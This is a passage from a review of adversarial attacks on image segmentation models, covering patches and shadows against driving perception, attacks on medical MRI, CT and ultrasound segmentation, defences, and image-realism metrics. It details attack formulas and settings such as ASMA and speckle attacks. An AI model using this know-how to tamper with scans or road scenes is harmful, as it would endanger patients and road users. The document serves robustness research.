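In Shekhar and colleagues' test, a patch trained against SegFormer lowered its mIoU by 0.36. Five of the six convolutional models lost between 0.04 and 0.13 to their own patches, but BiSeNetV2 lost 0.39. The comparison isn't quite even, because memory limits forced a smaller batch size for SegFormer, so its patch received about 45,000 updates and the others about 15,000. OmniPatch reduced SegFormer's performance less than the PIDNets', but that test used downscaled images, so the result is hard to interpret.

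Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*. They tested 14 models on Cityscapes with norm-bounded noise confined to a small square, and scored only the pixels outside it. A 100 × 100 pixel square reduced SegFormer's accuracy on those pixels from 0.73 to 0.25 with noise bounded at 16/255, and to 0.17 at 32/255. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone was far more robust. Moving the square from the centre to a corner made little difference to SegFormer, so an attacker would have more choice about where to place it.

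Those figures overstate what a single object could do, because the test combines three attacks on each picture and a billboard can show only one pattern at a time. Each attack is aimed at pixels that the previous ones missed, and a pixel counts as wrong if any of the three flips it. With larger squares, SegFormer's relative loss of accuracy rose from about 0.6 with one attack to 0.95 with five. Combining attacks is still a sensible way to find vulnerable pixels.

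Attacks on the whole image seem to give the opposite ranking. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), SegFormer withstood FGSM better than the convolutional DeepLabV3+. FGSM is a weak attack, so this result needs confirming with a stronger one before anyone relies on it.

### Weather, shadow and light

An attacker can also wait for bad light or cast a shadow. To simulate this in a robustness test, researchers edit a real photograph using a few physically meaningful settings, such as a shadow's position and darkness, and search for the values that cause the worst error. In a corruption test, they instead draw the settings at random or from a fixed list and report an average.

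Average performance over random shadows can differ greatly from the worst case found by searching. If 2% of possible shadows make a model miss a pedestrian, the average will look fine, but someone who tries 100 independent positions has an 87% chance of finding a shadow that causes a miss ($1-0.98^{100}$).

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues' weather results are of the random kind. They applied synthetic snow, a brightness change or noise to half of each picture, in squares of 256 pixels. The table gives the accuracy (%) at the highest severity, first inside the corrupted squares and then in the untouched ones.

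| Model | Clean | Snow | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 21.1 / 74.5 | 42.2 / 77.7 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 80.6 | 22.3 / 66.1 | 16.3 / 58.1 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 11.6 / 60.4 | 15.6 / 59.8 |

When snow or noise is added to half the image, SegFormer's predictions for the untouched half hold up much better than those of the convolutional models, but under adversarial squares they hold up worse. Testers can therefore learn very little about attacks from a good score on snow or noise, and a model chosen for its performance in bad weather may be more vulnerable to them. The snow also falls in square blocks, which no camera would record, so the test is better evidence of how errors spread than of how the models would perform in winter driving.

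The patch experiments also vary brightness and contrast, but only as conditions under which the patch must still work. AdvSPADE is closer to an adversarial lighting edit, but its changes in colour and light don't have to match a possible position of the sun, and it doesn't edit a real photograph. Neither line of work measures how well a segmentation model performs under the worst shadow or fog that could really occur.

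Such a test needs no new theory. With only a few settings, the tester can use a grid or random search instead of gradients. The edit should match the scene's geometry, so that a shadow falls across the kerb as a real one would, and stay consistent from frame to frame. The label map remains valid under added shadows as long as people can still see what is there, but it may not under heavy fog, which can hide a distant pedestrian from a human driver as well. The tester should report the worst result alongside the average over random settings and the number of settings tried.

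### What the car would do

Shekhar and colleagues write that false patches of fence or pavement in the road lead to emergency braking or abrupt turns. That is plausible, but they measured mIoU and did not test how a car would respond. Nesti, Rossolini, Aggarwal and Marchiori Pietrosanti and their colleagues also evaluated only the segmentation model's output. A 2025 survey, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, likewise describes the harm to segmentation as a fall in mIoU. In 2021, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* noted that nobody had studied whether attacks carry over to later stages of a driving system. It mentions billboard attacks on end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into driving commands, but those models have no separate label map to corrupt.

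A wrong label map does not always cause a wrong manoeuvre. Errors near a billboard may affect only pavement where the car would not drive, but they become dangerous if a pedestrian is standing there and about to cross. Timing also matters. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 20 metres before a billboard in 1.4 seconds, or about 29 frames at 20 frames per second. A planner that combines several frames, or checks the camera against radar, might ignore an error that flickers during that time. It might also react too late to a real pedestrian whom the segmentation model missed in half of the frames.

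Answering this requires a closed-loop test, in which the car acts on the model's output and its movement determines what the camera sees next. The attack on online map construction described earlier is only a partial test, because it ends with a planned path that no car drives.

CARLA provides most of what a segmentation test would need, including rendered billboards, correct label maps and a car that can drive. A tester could run the same route at several speeds, with identical traffic, using a blank billboard, a random patch and an optimised patch. The useful measurements are collisions, the smallest distance to each pedestrian, hard braking with nothing in the way, and sideways deviation from the lane. Also logging the share of each pedestrian's pixels that are labelled correctly in every frame would show which segmentation errors do not affect the car's driving.

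## Testing medical segmentation models

In a hospital, the next step after segmentation is often a measurement. A clinician takes a nodule's diameter or an organ's volume from the predicted outline and compares it with a threshold or an earlier scan. An attack can therefore do harm without hiding anything. Suppose a nodule is a sphere 20 mm across, and the model finds it but draws the outline slightly wrong:

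| Predicted outline | Dice on the central slice | Error in volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm too large all round | 0.90 | +33% |
| 1 mm too small all round | 0.90 | −27% |
| Correct size, 1.6 mm too far to one side | 0.90 | 0% |

Many medical models don't reach a Dice score of 0.90 even without an attack, yet two of these outlines would suggest that the nodule had grown by a third or shrunk by a quarter since the last scan. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, point out that segmentation errors could affect monitoring and decisions that depend on a nodule's size. A tester should therefore report the error in the measured size, including its sign. Some medical papers also give the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95), which measures how far apart two outlines are while ignoring the worst 5% of points.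 It shows a displaced boundary more clearly than Dice does, but not the direction of the error.

Medical images also have fewer classes than street scenes, often just a small lesion and its background. In that case, an attacker can only add pixels to the predicted lesion or remove them. Each type of scanner has its own defects, such as grainy speckle in ultrasound and uneven brightness in MRI, and a tester can imitate these to make changes that might appear in a real scan.

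### Who could alter a scan

The usual motive in these scenarios is money. For example, a clinic could alter images to support a false insurance claim. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks in ophthalmology, repeats two hypothetical examples from Finlayson and colleagues. In one, an insurer adds noise to borderline images so that fewer patients qualify for eye surgery. In the other, an ophthalmologist puts an adversarial pattern on the camera lens so that outside software labels every patient as ill, which would leave no altered file behind. Both examples involve classifiers, but an oversized outline from a segmentation model could also support a false claim.

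Other attackers might change the scan on its way to the model. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) mentions image archives, cloud services and data in transit as possible targets. Dietrich and McShannon consider an attacker who can only use the model. If a cloud service accepts uploaded scans and returns outlines, any account holder can test altered images, at least until the service limits queries.

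Zbrzezny and Grzybowski also summarise Finlayson and colleagues' technical reasons for concern. Medical imaging is highly standardised, so a perturbation doesn't have to survive changes in lighting and position as a roadside patch does. Most published methods share a basic structure, which should make a good surrogate easy to find. Experts often disagree about difficult cases, so they may not notice tampering with a borderline image.

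In most of the experiments, the attacker has the model's weights. This is a reasonable worst case because many researchers build on one public architecture, U-Net. An attacker who can only upload images would probably do less damage.

### Steering the model to a chosen outline

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs a believable output as well as a believable image. DAG aims to make the model misclassify every pixel, and the shapes of the resulting masks reveal the tampering. *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) therefore introduced the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack (ASMA), which pushes the model towards predicting the mask of another image in the same dataset.

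Let $Y^A$ be the target mask, $\hat Y_n$ the model's prediction at step $n$, and $g_{c,i}$ its score for class $c$ at pixel $i$. Each step changes the image $X_n$ to

$$X_{n+1}=X_n+\alpha_n\,\nabla_X\sum_c\;\sum_{i:\;Y^A_i=c,\;\hat Y_{n,i}\ne c} g_{c,i}(X_n),\qquad \alpha_n=\beta\,\text{IoU}(Y^A,\hat Y_n)+\tau$$

The inner sum includes only pixels that don't yet match the target. As more pixels match, fewer contribute to the gradient, so the attack would stall with a fixed step size. The step size $\alpha_n$ therefore grows with the overlap ($\beta$ and $\tau$ are constants). The attack aims for a small Euclidean distance $L_2$ from the original image but has no fixed budget.

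Ozbulak and colleagues attacked two U-Nets. One outlines the optic disc in retinal photographs to help assess glaucoma, and the other outlines skin lesions. The table gives averages over 1,000 adversarial images. IoU and pixel accuracy measure how closely the prediction matches the target mask.

| Version of the attack | Optic disc: IoU / pixel accuracy / $L_2$ | Skin lesion: IoU / pixel accuracy / $L_2$ |
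|---|---|---|
| All pixels, constant step | 47% / 94% / 4.60 | 43% / 88% / 11.76 |
| Unmatched pixels only, constant step | 94% / 99% / 2.82 | 89% / 98% / 4.11 |
| Unmatched pixels only, growing step (ASMA) | 97% / 99% / 2.47 | 89% / 98% / 3.88 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from leaving out the matched pixels, which is the same idea as the masked cross-entropy in the baseline attacks.

The perturbations are larger than they appear from the $L_2$ distances. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.17 on the retinal images and 0.16 on the skin images. Both are more than 40 steps out of 255, while norm-bounded tests commonly allow 8. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible, but they did not have doctors look at the images.

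A mask from another patient has the shape of an optic disc, but it may lie where the photograph shows none, and anyone who saw the outline drawn over the image would notice. The attack would work better on a system that reports only the measurement. The patient's own mask, slightly enlarged or shrunk, would be a more worrying target, and ASMA could use it without any change to the method.

Ozbulak and colleagues present ASMA as the first targeted attack on segmentation to produce a convincing shape of the attacker's choice. Metzen and colleagues had done something very similar in 2017, when they made a model output the label map of a different street.

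### Standard attacks on MRI

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on MRI. It covers attacks on six models that segment 3D scans, using one dataset of cardiac MRI and three that include CT. The pixel attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the iterative ones ran for 20 steps. Another attack, VAFA, removes information from the scan's frequency components, and people are not supposed to notice the loss. The table shows the average change in Dice, in percentage points. The transfer column gives the average for attacks built on a U-Net and tested on the other five models.

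| Attack | Cardiac MRI, white-box | Abdominal CT, white-box | Abdominal CT, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.3 | 0.7 | – |
| FGSM | 28.2 | 21.9 | 3.4 |
| PGD | 61.5 | 41.3 | 1.3 |
| CosPGD | 60.7 | 41.3 | 1.3 |
| VAFA | 33.0 | 56.2 | 43.4 |

On the CT scans, the pixel attacks hardly transferred, while VAFA kept about three quarters of its effect. VAFA may therefore be the best choice for an attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights. But it may also remove detail that any model would need, and a clinician would have to check whether the organs' edges are still visible.

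Malik and colleagues conclude that transformers are the most robust type of model because their Dice scores fell least on average. The advantage looks real on the abdominal CT scans, where the two transformer models had Dice scores of about 48% and 55% under PGD and the other four had 20% to 32%. But the conclusion is misleading for MRI. UNETR, which has a transformer encoder, fell least under PGD, but it started with the lowest score, and all six models had Dice scores of about 20% to 25% after the attack.

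Wang and Xu (2024), in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, ran a smaller test on MRI slices of the stomach and bowel. They attacked four variants of U-Net with FGSM at a budget of 0.009, or just over 2/255, and compared three losses. These are the Dice scores:

| Model | No attack | Dice + focal loss (used in training) | Focal loss | Binary cross-entropy |
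|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, VGG | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, ResNeXt | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| U-Net, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| U-Net++, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Attacks using cross-entropy were the strongest on every model, and those using the training loss were the weakest. A likely reason is that focal loss, used in training, multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^2$, so a pixel that the model gets right with $p_y=0.9$ counts a hundredth as much. This helps training concentrate on difficult pixels, but it weakens an attack, which needs to flip the easy ones.

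Wang and Xu report that the two EfficientNet models were the most vulnerable. This was true when the attack used the training loss, but with cross-entropy the EfficientNet U-Net lost the smallest share of its score. The rankings don't mean much because FGSM was the only attack.

### Models that take a text prompt

Some newer segmentation models outline whatever a text prompt describes. Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, fine-tuned one of these, CLIPSeg, on three kinds of medical image. They attacked the images with full access to the model's gradients and left the prompts unchanged. The table gives the Dice scores (%).

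| Attack | Polyps in endoscopy | Skin lesions | Heart ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 46.6 |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 67.6 | 80.2 | 73.3 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 79.2 | 90.4 | 34.2 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 58.4 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 47.8 | 83.2 | 15.2 |

PGD did not work properly here. On the polyp images, it did less damage with a budget of 0.03 than with 0.01, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. On the skin images, 40 steps of PGD did less damage than a single step of FGSM. A badly chosen step size could explain both results. At a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the stronger attack for each type of image reduced Dice to 68% for polyps, 80% for skin lesions and 34% for hearts. A better attack would reduce it further.

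Budathoki and Dhakal suggest that greyscale images are more vulnerable because an attack on a colour image has to disrupt three channels at once. But FGSM and PGD change all three channels at once, and at budgets of 0.03 and 0.1 FGSM did more damage to the colour polyp images than to the greyscale heart images. A tester could easily check whether rewording the prompt restores the correct outline, which would be more useful to know.

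### Moving organs and changing brightness

None of these pixel attacks tries to imitate what happens in a body or a scanner. Chen, Bentley and colleagues, whose attack on abdominal CT counts a 30% fall in an organ's Dice score as success, built their adversarial images from smooth changes instead. Their network reads a CT slice $I_0$ and outputs two things: a deformation $D$, which shifts each pixel horizontally and vertically, and a change in brightness $V$. The adversarial slice is

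$$I_{DV}=f_D(I_0,D)+V$$

where $f_D$ moves the pixels. The network is a cross between a variational autoencoder and a GAN. An encoder compresses the slice into two random codes, and separate decoders turn these into $D$ and $V$, so several draws give several attacks on the same slice. A discriminator pushes the result towards realism, and penalties keep $D$ and $V$ small.

The attack doesn't raise the segmentation loss as far as it can. It aims for a set value $\xi$ by minimising

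$$\big(\xi-\text{CE}_{\text{organs}}(S_0,S_{DV})\big)^2$$

where $\text{CE}_{\text{organs}}$ is the cross-entropy, over the organ pixels, between the target model's predictions before ($S_0$) and after ($S_{DV}$) the change. A larger $\xi$ gives a stronger attack. At $\xi=2$ the average Dice score of every organ fell by more than 30%, and Chen, Bentley and colleagues also tested the two kinds of change separately:

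| Change | Pancreas | Kidneys | Liver | Spleen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Deformation only | 70.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| Brightness only | 68.2% | 88.3% | 50.1% | 46.9% |
| Both | 53.6% | 60.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |

For every organ, the two kinds of change together lowered performance by more than the sum of their separate effects, so a tester who tries only one kind at a time could miss the worst failures.

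The deformation results may exaggerate the model's errors, though. If an attack moves the edge of the liver, the label map has to move with it. Chen, Bentley and colleagues don't mention moving the label map, and their attack loss compares the new prediction with the prediction for the unmoved slice. A model that followed the moved liver perfectly would still lose points if it were scored against the unmoved labels. The brightness-only results don't have this problem, and they already show falls of more than 40 points for the liver and spleen.

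*Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) raises the related objection that deformations from GANs may not be invertible, in which case a tester can't map the prediction back onto the original scan for comparison. The paper's method derives each deformation from a smooth velocity field, which makes the deformation invertible.

Its authors had started with brightness alone. MRI scans often contain a bias field, a gradual drift in brightness that comes from unevenness in the magnetic field. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, imitate it by multiplying the image by a smooth field $\Phi$:

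$$I'=I\times\Phi(c),\qquad |\Phi-1|\le 0.3$$

Here $c$ is a grid of 4 × 4 control points, and a smooth curve fills in the values between them. The attack takes a gradient step on these 16 numbers to move the new prediction as far as possible from the original. It can change brightness by up to 30%, far more than the usual pixel budgets allow. The label map stays valid because nothing in the image moves.

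Chen, Qin and colleagues tested a bias-field attack on a segmentation U-Net that outlines the muscle of the heart's left ventricle. But they designed the attack for training, and their main results describe the retrained models. They also applied the attack to scans that bias-correction software had already processed. In a hospital, the scanner introduces the bias field before that correction, which might remove much of it. A tester should therefore apply the field to the raw scan and then run the complete processing pipeline.

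### Speckle at the edge of a thyroid nodule

Dietrich and McShannon applied the same idea to ultrasound, but their attacker has no access to the model's weights. They trained a U-Net on video clips of thyroid nodules from Stanford and kept 31 of the 192 nodules for testing. The attacker can send the model 500 altered versions of each clip's middle frame, in 50 rounds of 10, and sees only the predicted masks.

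The Structured Speckle Amplification Attack (SSAA) makes each altered version as follows:

1. It takes the outline of the nodule from the model's prediction and measures every pixel's distance from it.
2. It gives each pixel a weight $w$, which is highest in a band near the outline. The band's centre lies 0 to 15 pixels from the outline, and its width also varies at random.
3. It draws noise $n$ from a Rayleigh distribution, which approximates natural speckle, and smooths it slightly.
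4. It multiplies the image by $1+a\,w\,n$, with a random strength $a$ between 0.03 and 0.20.

The Frequency-Domain Ultrasound Attack (FDUA) uses a Fourier transform to split the image into waves of different frequencies. It picks a random band of middle frequencies, which carry much of the tissue's texture. It then shifts the phases of the waves in that band by random amounts and rebuilds the image. Both attacks keep the version that gives the lowest Dice score.

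For comparison, Dietrich and McShannon ran SimBA, a generic attack that changes one pixel at a time by 0.05 and keeps the change if Dice falls. SSIM in the table measures similarity to the original image, with 1 for identical images, but it has limits as a stand-in for human judgement.

| Attack | Dice | Precision | Recall | Pixel accuracy | HD95 (pixels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 32.9 | 1 |
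| SSAA | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 47.6 | 0.94 |
| FDUA | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 40.9 | 0.82 |
| SimBA | 0.75 | – | – | – | – | >0.99 |

SSAA did the most damage. It made the model miss parts of nodules and mark healthy tissue as nodule, so recall (the share of the nodule that the model finds) and precision (the share of the predicted region that is nodule) fell sharply. Pixel accuracy fell by only three points because most of each image is background. The fall in Dice varied widely between patients, from 0.04 to 0.78.

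The comparison with SimBA gives limited support to Dietrich and McShannon's suggestion that attacks designed for ultrasound are much more effective than generic ones, because SimBA's perturbations were much smaller than SSAA's. SimBA's average $L_2$ distance was 0.29, which at 0.05 per pixel means that it changed only about 34 of the image's 65,536 pixels. SSAA's distance was 5.9, about twenty times as large. A generic attack with perturbations of similar size would have been a fairer baseline. The study also didn't test a single random draw of the same speckle, so it can't separate the damage due to the 500 queries from the damage that any speckle of that strength would cause.

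The search also decided which version to keep by comparing each prediction with the radiologists' mask, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge this and call the experiment a stress test. They suggest that a real attacker could instead try to move the prediction away from the model's first prediction. That might work nearly as well when the first prediction is good, but they didn't test it.

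An attacker would still face two practical obstacles. The attacks apparently changed the 256 × 256 images that go into the model. Someone with an upload account would have to alter the full-size image instead, and shrinking it could blur the added speckle. An attacker would also have to alter neighbouring frames consistently, because a clinician may look at the whole clip.

### Three defences without retraining

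Dietrich and McShannon also tested three defences that work on the image or the model's output and leave the model as it is:

- Randomised preprocessing makes five copies of the image, rescales and blurs each by a random amount, and averages the predicted probabilities.
- Denoising blurs the image slightly and then replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood.
- The stochastic ensemble also makes five copies but adds random shifts, noise and brightness changes. It gives each prediction more weight where it agrees with the majority.

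| Defence | Dice, no attack | Dice, SSAA | Dice, FDUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Randomised preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Denoising | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic ensemble | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

All three helped significantly against SSAA, and denoising recovered the most, about 36% of the lost Dice score. None helped significantly against FDUA. But with 31 images, the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting improvements as small as those observed, so Dietrich and McShannon rightly call that result inconclusive.

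They also describe the harm to results on unattacked images as negligible. This is true of Dice, but not of the outline. Denoising raised recall on unattacked images from 0.76 to 0.81 and lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.76, which means the model drew larger nodules. HD95, which measures error in the outline, rose from 32.9 to 40.8 pixels. Under SSAA, HD95 was slightly worse with each of the three defences than with none. A hospital that measures nodules might therefore get a better Dice score but a systematic error in size.

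The attacks were also easier to defend against than they should have been, because Dietrich and McShannon created the adversarial images against the undefended model and then added the defences. They argue that an attacker might not know about a defence added later, but an attacker who uses queries doesn't need to know. The queries go to the defended system, so the search would favour speckle that survives the denoising. A fair test would repeat all 500 queries against each defended system.

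### A diffusion attack on chest X-rays

Pal and colleagues used a diffusion model to redraw the whole image. Their attack targets classifiers, which predict whether an X-ray shows a disease, so it is only indirect evidence about segmentation. The attack encodes a real X-ray, adds noise, and uses a frozen diffusion model to reconstruct the image under the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word. It adjusts the text encoder until the reconstructed image changes the classifier's prediction.

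Pal and colleagues' attack lowered one classifier's AUROC for detecting collapsed lung tissue from 0.79 to 0.39. (AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks ill patients above healthy ones, and 0.5 is chance level.) They found the attack stronger than PGD on all three classifiers they tested, but their PGD baseline looks weak because it lowered another classifier's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745 on the same task.

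*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also attacks classifiers. It uses a segmentation model to find the lesion and confine the perturbation to that area, so readers searching for attacks on medical segmentation can easily mistake it for one.

Of these groups, only Pal and colleagues report a clinician's assessment of the adversarial images. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the single-disease test and 73.8% in the multi-disease test. Because the attack changed the clinician's interpretation of about a quarter of the multi-disease images, some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been correct readings of altered images. The assessment was also small, and Pal and colleagues say that it needs several radiologists and a measure of their agreement.

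The segmentation studies instead used numerical measures of how much the images changed. Ozbulak and colleagues measured pixel distances, and Chen, Bentley and colleagues used the average change per pixel. Malik and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares images by the features that a neural network computes from them. Dietrich and McShannon used SSIM and say they did not establish whether people would notice the changes. Even a study like Pal and colleagues' wouldn't be enough for segmentation, because the edge of a lesion can move without changing the diagnosis. Clinicians would have to redraw the outline on the altered scan without seeing the original.

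## Checking that the images look real and keep their labels

An error on a generated image counts against a segmentation model only if the image looks real, its content matches the label map used for scoring, and the model mislabels what the image shows. An image can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If a generator draws a hedge where the label map has a wall, the scene may look real, but a model that correctly labels the hedge as vegetation is marked wrong. If the generator makes the road purple and the model mislabels it, the label map still fits and the mistake is the model's, but the image doesn't look real. If the model mislabels a realistic wall just as badly when the generator runs without the attack, the error is real but the attack didn't cause it.

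### What FID, SSIM and LPIPS compare

Most papers on generated scenes support their claim of realism with FID. The calculation starts with Inception, a classifier trained on everyday photographs, which turns every image into 2,048 feature values. FID then summarises the photographs by the mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ of their features, does the same for the generated images ($\mu_g$, $\Sigma_g$), and measures the distance between the two summaries:

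$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, this would be $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, so two sets get a low FID if their features have similar averages and vary in similar ways.

FID scores a whole set, so a few badly broken scenes among 500 hardly change it. It also doesn't use the label maps, so shuffling them among the generated scenes would leave FID unchanged even though nearly every map would be wrong. Inception learned its features from everyday photographs, so they may also fail to capture a blurred lesion or an impossible gap in a LiDAR scan.

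FID also depends on the number of images. Even if both sets come from the same source, their sample means differ by chance, so the first term of FID has an expected value of $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)/N_r+\text{Tr}(\Sigma)/N_g$ instead of zero, where $N_r$ and $N_g$ are the sizes of the two sets. Small sets therefore look worse than large ones. Cityscapes has only 500 validation photographs, far too few to estimate a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix well. Shen and colleagues don't state how many images they used to compute FID. If they used a different number from Park and colleagues, that could be one reason the two papers' FID scores for ordinary SPADE on Cityscapes don't match.

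A hospital could replace Inception with a network trained on medical scans, much as FRID does for laser scans, but it should choose one that the attack doesn't fool.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares an image with a reference. Within a small window of each image it calculates the mean brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ between the two:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

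The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead compares the features $f^l$ that a pretrained classifier computes at several layers $l$:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(f^l_{hw}(x)-f^l_{hw}(y)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here the features have unit length at each position, and the weights $w_l$ come from people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Identical images have an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

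The original SSIM works on greyscale images, so it can't detect a colour change that doesn't affect brightness. It also drops when a picture shifts by a few pixels, which people would hardly notice. LPIPS is based on a neural network, which an attack can fool like any other. Both measures average over the whole image. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who covers 0.5% of a street photograph, replacing that person with road might lower SSIM to 0 in the affected windows, but the score for the whole picture would still be about 0.995.

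AdvSPADE's images have no original to compare with. A tester can calculate SSIM and LPIPS against a clean counterpart, but these scores measure how much the attack changed the image, not whether it looks realistic, since the counterpart may not look realistic itself.

### AdvSPADE's crowd tests

Shen and colleagues also had people judge 250 adversarial images from each dataset through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three workers answered each question, with a limit of three minutes, and the researchers used the majority answer.

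In the first test, workers saw an image and a label map and decided whether they matched. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The majority was right for 94.4% of the Cityscapes pairs and 98.0% of the ADE20K pairs.

Even so, a mismatched pair is usually easy to spot. A bedroom clearly doesn't fit the map of a street, and the slightly lower result on Cityscapes may just reflect how similar German streets are. The test provides little evidence about single regions, because an image missing one of its pedestrians would still fit its own map far better than another scene's. The 94.4% combines matched and mismatched pairs and corresponds to 14 wrong answers. If all 14 were on the 125 matched pairs, workers rejected 11% of the adversarial images. On ADE20K that worst case is 4%.

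This coarse check is probably enough for AdvSPADE's claim. If people agree that the layout matches and the model still gets over 95% of the pixels wrong, most of those errors must be the model's. The check wouldn't be enough for an attack that hides pedestrians, whose success can depend on half a percent of the image.

In the second test, workers saw a label map with two generated images, one from AdvSPADE and one from ordinary SPADE, and chose the more appropriate image for the map. They chose the AdvSPADE image in 68.4% of cases on Cityscapes and 75.2% on ADE20K. Shen and colleagues call this a fidelity test and conclude that the images have competitive visual quality. But the workers judged fit to the map, and an image can fit its map well and still look artificial.

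This result is odd because there is no obvious reason why adding an attack should make images fit their label maps better, and on ADE20K the attack made FID much worse. With 250 comparisons per dataset, chance can't explain preferences this strong. Perhaps the two generators differed in some other way, such as how long they trained.

Neither test included a photograph, yet Shen and colleagues write in their introduction that the crowd evaluation showed their samples to be indistinguishable from natural images. At best, the tests show that AdvSPADE's images fit their label maps about as well as ordinary SPADE images do.

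### Choosing between a photograph and a fake

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, developed two attacks on classifiers that work by altering photographs. cAdv recolours a photograph by feeding chosen colour hints to a colourisation network, and tAdv adds texture from an image of the class the attacker wants the model to predict.

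For each attack, workers saw an adversarial image and its original together for three seconds and picked the realistic one. At least 10 workers judged each of 600 pairs, and 598 people took part in total. The score is the share of trials in which workers chose the adversarial image, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Two norm-bounded attacks | 0.506 and 0.497 |
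| cAdv, four settings | 0.427 to 0.476 |
| tAdv, four settings | 0.406 to 0.433 |

Bhattad and colleagues report average realism scores of 0.476 for cAdv and 0.433 for tAdv, but these are for the best settings. The averages over the four settings are 0.453 and 0.419. The most realistic version of cAdv was also among the weaker ones against defences. It fooled an adversarially trained classifier on 10% of images, while a slightly less realistic version (0.437) fooled it on 19%.

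The score can be near 0.5 even if some fakes are obvious. If workers spot the fake in a share $q$ of the trials and guess in the rest, the score is $0.5(1-q)$. A score of 0.476 would then mean that they spotted the fake in about 5% of trials, and 0.406 in about 19%. With at least 6,000 judgements per attack, even 0.476 is more than three standard errors below 0.5 if the judgements are independent. So Bhattad and colleagues are right that workers found the task hard, but workers did see some difference in only three seconds.

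### The missing score for photographs

Poursaeed and colleagues tested the images they had made with StyleGAN to attack classifiers. They used 2,400 adversarial images from each of two versions of the attack, one that changed the fine random detail and one that changed the style. Three workers chose a class for each image, and the majority vote matched the intended class for 99.7% of the detail-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones.

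In a second experiment, workers judged whether images were real or generated. They called 74.7% of the clean generated images real, compared with 74.3% of the detail-based adversarial images and 70.8% of the style-based ones. Attacking through the style variables therefore lowered the share judged real by about 4 points, while attacking through the detail barely changed it. This design is better than AdvSPADE's because it separates the effect of the attack from that of the generator.

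Workers also judged 2,400 photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues don't report how many the workers called real. A figure of 76% would mean that StyleGAN's images were nearly as convincing as photographs, while 95% would mean that people noticed something wrong with many of the generated images before any attack. The labels in this study describe the whole image, so they can't show whether each region kept its label. Poursaeed and colleagues didn't run either experiment on their segmentation images.

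### How SCOOTER tests for realism

SCOOTER is a standard procedure for such studies. Fazlija and colleagues designed it for attacks that alter an existing photograph $x$ into $x'$. Part of their definition is that people must not find $x'$ noticeably more modified than real photographs, and they turn this into a measurable limit:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big|\le\Delta$$

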